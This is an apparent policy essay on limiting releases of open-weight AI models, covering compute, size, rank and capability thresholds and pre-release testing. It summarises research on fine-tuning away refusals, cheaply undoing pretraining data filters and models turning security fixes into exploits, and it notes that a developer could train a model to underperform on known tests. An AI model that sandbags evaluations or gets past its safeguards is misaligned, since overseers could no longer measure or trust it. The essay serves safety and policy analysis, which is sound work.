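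In the other precedent, a government ordered the removal. In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published the design files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. On 8 May the US State Department told the group to take them down while it decided whether publishing them online amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence. Defense Distributed complied, but users had already uploaded the files to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that ignored such requests.

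Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015, partly on the ground that computer files are protected speech. A district court refused to suspend the restriction, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2016. In June 2018 the government unexpectedly settled, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its costs. Wilson planned to relaunch the site on 1 August and started posting files a few days early. A group of states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement from taking effect. Wilson then offered to sell the files to Americans by post, at whatever price they chose.

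In 2020 the administration moved most of these files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, which require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. The states won another injunction, but an appeals court lifted it in 2021. After eight years the government had a rule that could restrain an identifiable publisher, but nobody had recovered the 2013 copies.

The delay may have done some good at first, since the Liberator was a poor weapon and making one took patience. But hobbyists kept improving the designs, and in 2020 an anonymous group released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that people could build without buying regulated gun parts. By then, the original files mattered less than the community that had formed around improving them.

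The largest models are easier to control than files for 3D-printed guns, because running these models requires a data centre, whereas a 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a spare room.

### Whether old weights become less dangerous

The value of a limit that covers only future releases depends on whether already public models remain dangerous over the years. They will gradually stop being a threat if defences improve faster than people learn to get more out of them. Otherwise, they will remain a threat that the limit does not address.

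The most informative test so far used GLM-5.3 and the web browser Firefox. Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, so a security fix is visible before the update reaches users. Anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes and up to 48 hours for each attempt. The model built web pages that could steal a file from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

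All six versions came out after Z.ai had published the weights. The model had not changed, but each new fix gave it another flaw to exploit, so Firefox's repairs did not by themselves make the model obsolete. The $1,000 does not cover most of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment for the attacks. A lone criminal might not manage that, but if someone shared a finished set-up, the next attacker could avoid most of the cost.

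The same experiment also gives reasons for optimism. A similar effort against Google's Chrome, costing around $100,000, failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so those attacks should now be harder to repeat with the same weights. Mozilla also plans to stagger some fixes so that an attacker who learns of one flaw is less likely to find a second one to combine with it (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*).

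Defenders also have better models than the public does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. If defenders fix a flaw first, attackers with an old model can't exploit it on an updated computer, but many organisations update slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

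Old models also gain abilities after release. Alpaca was an early case of cheap fine-tuning making existing weights more useful, and ARTEX shows that better surrounding software can make a model more capable without changing its weights. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated their best performance. Distillation from newer closed models would also transfer some frontier progress to old open models, even if nobody released new weights. There is no good estimate of how much these methods can add. They probably cannot turn a small, old model into a frontier one, since LLaMA's many descendants fell well behind newer models.

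But people abandoned LLaMA because better open models kept arriving, and a limit on future releases alone would stop new ones from arriving. Programmers who now move to a new model every few months would instead put their effort into the best models still legally available, and those models would improve more than LLaMA did.

The Firefox evidence is also too optimistic for the attack assumed here. Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but defences against explosives and pathogens depend on slower measures such as vaccines, controls on chemicals and checks by companies that make DNA to order. An old model's advice on these weapons stays as useful as it was on the day of release, and fine-tuning on specialist data could make it more useful. A limit on future releases alone would therefore work best where current models are still too weak to help much with killing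 people. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to think this was true of biology in mid-2025, but the public models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

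## Setting a threshold that covers only future frontier models

Nobody can recall public weights, so a release limit must apply mainly to models that are still unpublished. The law has to define which new models it covers, in terms a developer can apply before publishing. Legislators could use training compute, the number of weights, rank on public leaderboards, or dangerous abilities found in testing. China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 uses compute, size and rank. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that a model has to meet only one of these three criteria.

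### Training compute

Thresholds are usually based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 and China's draft set the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can calculate their own total in advance, but outsiders must trust the developer's records or estimate from the hardware, because the total can't be determined from the weights alone.

Mistral's newest model, Large 4, shows how rough such an estimate can be. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. Mistral gives 3,800 chips in its own announcement, a difference too small to matter here. It does not give the speed at which the chips worked, so that has to be an assumption. Suppose each chip managed between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ useful operations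 per second, which is roughly 16 to 40% of its advertised top speed. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is:

- at the low speed, 4,000 × 5.2 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- at the high speed, 4,000 × 5.2 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's threshold falls within this range, so an outsider can't tell whether Large 4 is above or below it. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral's documents do not state how the model is classed. California's threshold of 10²⁶ is much higher, and at these speeds 4,000 chips would need between nine months and two years to reach it. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Mistral has plans for 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which could reach it in two to five months. A threshold that exempts Mistral today might therefore cover its next large model.

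Chinese developers are in a similar position. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and adds that no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached 10²⁶. A release limit set at 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would therefore cover none of the strongest Chinese open-weight models, and it almost certainly wouldn't cover Large 4. It would apply mostly to American models whose developers keep the weights private anyway.

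Legislators could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same as the largest Chinese runs of 2026, which produced much more capable models. Developers with little compute have a strong incentive to use it efficiently, and Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times more efficiently than its predecessor, K2, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). If that is right, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the old design needs 4 × 10²⁵ with the new one, and a second improvement of the same size would reduce that to 1.6 × 10²⁵.

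The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it keeps regulators' workload manageable but lets developers release models that the rule would have covered a year earlier.

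A developer can stay under a compute threshold without stopping training early by using compute for activities that the law may not count, such as generating training text with another model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that developers could do this on a large scale, since most R&D compute already goes to work other than final training runs. A sensible law would count every stage that shapes the finished weights, including generating training data, though it would still miss gains from better methods.

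### Size

The number of weights, which developers call the parameter count, is the easiest of the four to check. Anyone who has a model's files can count its weights, even if the files were posted anonymously on a torrent site. China's draft sets the threshold at 2 trillion. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that cross it, including Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

A compute threshold can miss a very large model if it is a mixture of experts, a design with many specialised parts, only a few of which are used at each step. For this reason, ChinaTalk considers size a much better guide than compute to the strongest Chinese models. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its weights at a time. By the 6 × N × D rule of thumb, which counts only the weights in use, a model like that would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after about 32 trillion tokens of text and 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion.

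But size is a poor guide to ability too. The table shows scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Tom's Hardware reported the overall scores, and the hacking scores come from its reporting and from a chart that Mistral published with Large 4's weights.

| Model | Total weights | Weights in use | Overall score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 46 | 56 |
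| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 45 | 36 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 44 | 41 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 42 | 50 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 38 | 50 |

The threshold of 2 trillion weights covers only Kimi K3, yet two much smaller models score higher overall. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Kimi K3 on hacking with about a ninth of the weights. A threshold low enough to include GLM-5.3-Flash would also include many larger but weaker models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and an overall score of only 36.

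Developers can easily stay under a size limit because they choose how many weights a model has. A developer that planned a model with 2.2 trillion weights could instead build one with 1.9 trillion and train it for longer, probably with little loss of capability.

### Rank on public leaderboards

China's draft also covers models that have reached a "global leading" level, which it defines as ranking in the world's top ten. The cutoff rises as models improve, so legislators don't have to keep revising a number. The ranking also covers small models that perform unusually well.

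The difficulty is choosing the list. According to ChinaTalk, the draft names no ranking body, and a model might need a licence if it ranks in the top ten for overall performance, a special skill, volume of use, training efficiency or even safety. A model's rank also varies between lists. Kimi K3 topped one of Arena's coding leaderboards at its launch in July, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, according to The Information, but in late November it was 22nd on Arena's general list. Mistral says that Large 4 is among the top five in the world on Artificial Analysis's hacking index, although several Chinese open models beat it overall.

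A model's rank also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A top-ten list will always cover ten models, whether or not any of them could help someone kill people. A dangerous model drops off the list when ten better ones appear, while remaining just as dangerous. This matters more for a release limit than for most rules, because a developer could wait until its model fell to eleventh place and then publish it freely.

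Developers can influence their rank in other ways. A model has no rank until people outside the company have used it, so a developer could publish the weights the day it first shows the model. It could also submit a weak version for ranking and publish a stronger one.

### Measured dangerous capability

The last option is to cover a model if tests show that it can do specific dangerous things, such as taking over a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. This fits the purpose of the limit most closely, because it covers dangerous models of any size and exempts harmless ones, such as a huge translation model.

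It also requires the most from officials. A developer can't be sure of the result until it has trained the model, and testers can miss abilities they did not think to look for. The result also depends heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for a time because of its hacking ability, has the lowest hacking score in the table. A rule that relied on that index alone would have treated GLM-5.3 as less dangerous than the smaller model in its family.

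A model can also score low because it refuses to do the tasks. On one part of the hacking index, where models must reproduce a real flaw and then fix it, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis marks both as having declined some of the tasks. Since users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, officials would have to apply the threshold to the model's score without them.

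Developers can also stay under the threshold by making the model less capable. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule achieves its purpose if the ability is really gone, but not if the model passes the test and a few days of fine-tuning can then restore the ability.

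Compute and size thresholds are easy to apply but only loosely related to danger, while capability tests are expensive and slow. The most workable arrangement is probably to use them in sequence. Developers whose models exceed a low compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to notify the authority and submit the model for testing, and the test result would determine whether they could publish it. The authority would also need the power to require testing of models below the threshold, since small models such as GLM-5.3-Flash can perform well. Leaderboard results would help it spot such models, but they are a poor basis for a legal duty.

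### Exempting whatever is no stronger than public models

Whichever measure they choose, legislators must decide whether to restrict a new model that is no stronger than one people can already download. A relative threshold exempts such a model. The January 2025 US export rule, which covered the weights of closed models and which the government rescinded that May, had a similar exemption. There is a good case for exempting these models, because if anyone can download an equally capable Chinese model, forbidding an American or French company to publish its own harms that company a lot and deprives attackers of very little.

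The rule covers a new model only if it scores higher than the strongest model whose weights are already public. When someone publishes a stronger model, the threshold rises to that model's score. It never falls, because published weights stay public.

Suppose E is 100, and two developers inside the rule have unpublished models that score 104 and 108. (The 8-point gap between the best public and best private models matches the gap on Epoch AI's index in May 2026.) The rule covers both models. Then a company in a country outside the rule legally publishes a model that scores 107. E becomes 107 for everyone, so the developer with the 104-point model may publish it without the authority's approval. If the outside company publishes again a few months later, the 108-point model will probably become exempt as well.

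Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. Chen reports in *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month after the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns. Moonshot said K3's performance approached Fable's. It published the weights on 27 July (TrendForce, *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models*, 2026). Under a relative threshold, American developers could have published anything up to K3's level from that day on, so the least cautious country would in effect set the limit for all the others.

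A relative threshold can also rise without any foreign release, because tests are imprecise. If testers can't distinguish models 2 points apart, a developer can release a model 2 points better than the best public one and call it equal. After ten such releases, E has risen by 20 points. The authority can prevent this by comparing every new model with a fixed reference model named in the rule and changing the reference only through a formal decision.

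Models of similar ability can also pose different levels of danger. GLM-5.3-Flash scores 2 points below Kimi K3 overall, so a relative threshold based on that score would exempt it once K3 was public. But Tom's Hardware lists a cost of $0.25 per test task for GLM-5.3-Flash and $2.00 for K3. If K3's cost kept hackers away, as TeamT5 believed, a model with nearly the same ability at an eighth of the price could attract many more of them. The comparison should therefore include what the model costs to use.

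Stolen weights raise a harder problem. If a thief posts a closed model online and the rule counts it as public, the theft raises the limit for everyone. If the rule doesn't count it, developers must hold back models weaker than one people can already download. It is probably better to count stolen weights only after the authority has confirmed that working copies are spreading, since a limit on future models can't stop those copies. But this gives developers that want to release their own weights a reason to hope for leaks.

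### The cut-off date

The law must also say which event puts a model before or after the cut-off date. The first public release of the complete weights is a better choice than the end of training, which only the developer sees and could easily misstate. Hosting sites record the release date, and investigators can save a hash of each file to show later which version was exempt. Weights shared only privately with customers before the cut-off should not count as released, because otherwise a company could exempt a model by sending it to one partner.

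Any future cut-off date encourages developers to publish before it. China's draft would not apply to technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk says gives companies a reason to rush out models that would exceed the thresholds. Developers could do this within weeks. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own servers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, so a law announced on 6 October and taking effect on 1 November would not have covered it. Developers in a rush would also shorten the safety testing that they now do voluntarily. After an attack, announcing a future cut-off could therefore leave the public with a larger number of dangerous models than if the government had said nothing.

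But developers don't always rush. Ding and Anderson report that after the draft appeared, Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. A company that depends on its government's goodwill may prefer to withhold weights before it has to. A company is less likely to be this cautious if it expects to win in court, or if the rule comes from a foreign government that can't enforce it against the company.

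The obvious remedy is to make the announcement date the cut-off and temporarily hold covered releases while officials write the full rule. China took a similar but milder step when it required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day it published the draft. However, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted on 20 November that the registration duty was in force while the technologies and activities it covered remained unsettled. An equally vague hold on publication would do more damage, so the hold should use a number that developers can look up in their own records, such as compute. Officials could replace that number with capability tests once they have the staff to run them. The hold should also expire automatically after a few months so that a poor emergency measure does not become permanent.

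### New versions, distilled models and small models

Even a well-chosen cut-off does not settle whether an exempt model remains exempt after someone improves it. Mistral kept training Large 4 for three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. If Mistral had published the preview weights before a cut-off and the improved weights after it, the law would have to specify whether the second set counted as a new model.

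If every later version inherits the exemption, a developer can keep improving an exempt model for years, and further training can add a great deal of capability. DeepSeek made R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, by further training its earlier model V3. Under such a rule, DeepSeek could have published R1 because V3 was already public. Epoch AI counts the two as a single model in its projections, but acknowledges that some variants could be significant in their own right.

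Treating every version as new is too strict, because it would require a licence for a translation update or a security fix and would cover thousands of hobbyists. Legislators could instead limit additional compute. European Commission guidelines suggest that someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a developer after using about a third of the original training compute. If Mistral had used all its chips at full speed for the extra three weeks, it would have added about 35%, just over that fraction. This would also raise the earlier estimate for Large 4 to between 1.1 and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, entirely above the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently, so the true figure is probably lower. The safest rule would add up the compute from successive versions, so that a developer can't avoid the limit by dividing one large project into small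 updates, and would require a new test whenever a developer claims a large gain in a dangerous skill.

Distilled models are harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a covered model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps it closed, and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴. The small model is below every compute threshold in use, but it may have much of the large model's dangerous capability. The law could count the large model's compute towards the small one's total. That would work reasonably well inside one company, whose records show which models were trained on another model's answers, but it would also cover a tiny customer-service model that learned only a polite tone from the large one. To avoid this, the authority could test models distilled from covered ones and use the results to decide which to cover.

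The rule would work less well when the teacher model belongs to another company. A company that distils a rival's model through thousands of customer accounts has no reason to admit it, and web text now contains so much AI writing that similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation. Distillation may also explain less of the progress of Chinese open models than people assume. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenged the idea that these models advance simply by learning from American ones. If he is right, even a perfect ban on publishing distilled models would leave most of the problem unsolved.

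Small models will eventually match today's frontier models, whether or not they are distilled from larger ones, and will do so within about a year if Epoch AI's finding about home graphics cards still holds. A limit that covers only the frontier models of the day would therefore stop a large company from publishing a dangerous model in 2027 but let a small company publish an equally dangerous one in 2028. This is the same objection Governor Newsom made to California's bill, except that here the small models arrive later.

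To prevent it, legislators would have to tie the threshold to a fixed level of danger and leave it there as the frontier advances. A fixed threshold would conflict with a relative one whenever a foreign developer published a model above it, so they would have to decide in advance which one applies. Within a few years, the fixed threshold would also cover many models behind the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's figure, and most were too obscure for its list of notable models. An authority that had planned to examine a few dozen models a year from well-known companies would have to find and test hundreds, many from developers it had never heard of.

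## Testing a model before its weights are released

A threshold only determines which models the authority examines. Under a licensing system, the authority must then rule on each of those models, which takes four steps. First, testers measure what the model can do with its online filters off. Second, they fine-tune it as an attacker might and measure it again. Third, they compare the better of the two results with the best model already public. Fourth, the authority permits, delays or refuses the release. Companies and government institutes have made the individual measurements, but no public account up to early December 2026 appears to describe an authority taking one model through all four steps.

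### Measuring the model without its filters

A commercial chatbot's protection comes partly from the model's own refusals and partly from classifiers on the company's servers. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the classifiers, so a test through the company's ordinary service would measure protection that the downloaded model lacks.

Classifiers can hide a serious weakness in a model, as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found when it tested a closed OpenAI model before launch. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without classifiers and one with no biological safeguards at all. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although every version with full safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that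 refused them all. A test of only the full product would have missed the problem, which would have mattered if OpenAI had been about to publish the weights.

Testers must also let the model work for as long as an attacker would. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences, and two closed OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, it would have recorded about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes as failures.

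The number of attempts also matters. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes seven attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, and a model that failed all ten could still have a true rate of about 25%.

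### Fine-tuning it as an attacker would

Users can alter an open-weight model after its release, so before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an altered version could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

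The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice problems from security contests.

The biology results show why a licence needs this step. On a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that task. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3, with o3's refusals removed, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below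 "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the fine-tuned model's gain on professional contest problems was within the margin of error. No version broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional problems. An attacker can make that many tries when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but on a live network they would probably expose the attacker.

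OpenAI's result is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the training sets were small and the surrounding software was simple. The team also did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and acknowledged that doing so might have helped more than their method did. OpenAI had a conflict of interest, since it was testing a model it wanted to release. SecureBio's outside tests reduced that problem, and they also placed the fine-tuned model about level with o3. A licensing authority should run the fine-tuning itself, or at least choose the method and watch the work.

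### Comparing it with the best public model

A new model needs to be compared with existing open models because blocking one that adds nothing to what attackers can already download would protect nobody. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, though often only slightly. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model that could search the web. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without web search. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small.

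The comparison was uneven, though, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The others might have improved as much with fine-tuning, so gpt-oss's lead may have been smaller than it looked. An authority should therefore fine-tune its reference model too. It would need to do this only once for each reference model, and could then use the fine-tuned copy to judge many applications.

The authority would also have to say how large a lead is too large. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI combine hacking results on a scale where 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 40 points ahead has about a 56% chance, and a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. A rule could set the permitted lead in points, but that lead would have to exceed the measurement error, or chance would decide many cases.

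Small leads can add up over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned, so the authority also needs a fixed limit on what a fine-tuned model can do. It could permit any model that stays below that limit and whose lead is within the margin.

Whether to delay or refuse the release of a model that exceeds the margin should depend on what waiting would achieve. A delay is useful when the risk is hacking, because defenders can use the model privately to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. It is much less useful when the risk is that the model could help someone with a pathogen, unless officials can name the vaccine or screening system that will be ready when the delay ends. Under its voluntary release policy, described in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek also judges each risk area separately against the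 strongest open model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer whose model fails will want to change it and apply again. More refusal training won't help, because the testers will remove it. A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the filtering of training data on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strict version discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1%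 of the training compute.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biology related to weapons, they scored no better than chance when they could not compare the answer choices. The team then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within at most several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

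A model that lacks certain information can still use it if someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The models were also weak by commercial standards, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which is part of what someone would need in a laboratory.

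Research in 2026 has made the resistance look much weaker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that an attacker who already has suitable data could carry out one of these fine-tuning attacks in about 10 hours on a modern chip, for about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had expected data to be the main obstacle, because the harmless research dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. A lone novice might not be able to get the data, but a well-funded group could, and once anyone posted the fine-tuned weights, others could use them without data or skill.

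Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. At 3 billion weights, the filtered model was clearly worse than an unfiltered one at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins. The loss was large for one family of viruses and almost none for some others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

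Undoing the filter took three to six times as much computing when the model grew from 650 million to 3 billion weights, about a 4.6-fold increase in size. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This extrapolation from protein models to much larger models is crude, but it gives little reason to expect that size alone will make filtering durable.

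Partial filtering may do even less. OpenAI roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the model with one trained on the full amount. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. An authority should not count a filter as a safeguard until its own testers have tried to undo it.

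Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which a developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights and deletes those weights before release. The developer could then keep the full model for approved researchers and publish the reduced one. The largest language models in the work they cite had 5 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

### What government testers have managed so far

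CAISI and AISI have tested several open-weight models, mostly after the weights were public. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found that it trailed the leading American models and improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and placed it about eight months behind American models. DeepSeek's own report had rated the model roughly level with those current at the time, and this discrepancy is a good reason not to base a licence on a developer's figures.

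But government figures need checking too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda and noted that an independent index showed a steady gap, while CAISI's figures showed a widening one. AISI found that on short hacking tasks the same DeepSeek model performed like a closed model released five months earlier, though it did worse on simulated networks. The two institutes measured different things, so neither result refutes the other. A licence law that does not name its tests in advance would let the authority choose between such results.

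*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came closest to a test before the weights were released. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The assessment appeared on 23 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

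Kimi K3 would have done badly on the first comparison in the licence test because it was clearly ahead of the best public model. A delay would have been a reasonable ruling, but neither institute had the power to order one. Their assessment covered only hacking, and they ran a reduced set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They did not report doing any adversarial fine-tuning.

These cases and the earlier laboratory trial give a rough idea of how long a full test would take.

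| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| One median run on AISI's hardened network | 15 to 43 hours |
| Four fine-tuning attacks on a 6.9-billion-weight model (O'Brien and colleagues) | About 17 hours on two chips |
| Joint hacking assessment of Kimi K3 | 7 days from launch to publication |
| SecureBio's biology assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from access to final report |
| Laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial | 8 weeks |

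An authority with staff and tests ready could probably finish the automated work in three to six weeks, including fine-tuning a frontier-sized model. A new trial with human volunteers would take several months, including recruitment and analysis. Because open models trail closed ones by about the same length of time, the authority could not run a trial for every application. It could instead run trials on the reference models and use faster tests to judge whether a new model is more capable than they are.

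### How the test can go wrong

A model can pass testing and later turn out to be dangerous. On AISI's hardened network, models devised experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any of its earlier networks. A model tested only on those earlier networks might have had the same abilities without AISI seeing them. Safeguards can also fail after release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers got round a specialist biology model's data filter by fine-tuning the model on data from 110 viruses that infect people. It also found that 61.5% of the biology tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. Many such tools are far too small to reach a compute threshold.

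Some dangerous behaviour may also not appear in testing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A developer in any country that knows the tests in advance can train its model to do badly on them. Testers can make this harder by fine-tuning the model to perform well, but they can't be sure that they have recovered all its abilities. They should keep some tests secret and retain a copy of the submitted weights, so that they can investigate if a new technique appears.

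A second problem is that the same knowledge can serve a doctor and an attacker. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes SecureBio's refusal test, which sorts biology prompts into three groups: those on topics so dangerous that developers should restrict them, those that should be open to verified researchers, and those that should be open to everyone. The provider of a closed service can check who is asking, but an open-weight model gives the same answers to every user. Its developer must either release the middle group's knowledge to everyone or withhold it from the researchers who need it.

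Hacking ability is even harder to separate from general skill. OpenAI's fine-tuned model failed mostly because it was weak at planning and using tools, which suggests that a model good at long programming tasks will tend to become good at attacks too. Filtering out documents about hacking would not remove that general skill, and a developer who removed it would have a much worse product. An authority that refused every model with a strong hacking score would also leave defenders without a capable open model.

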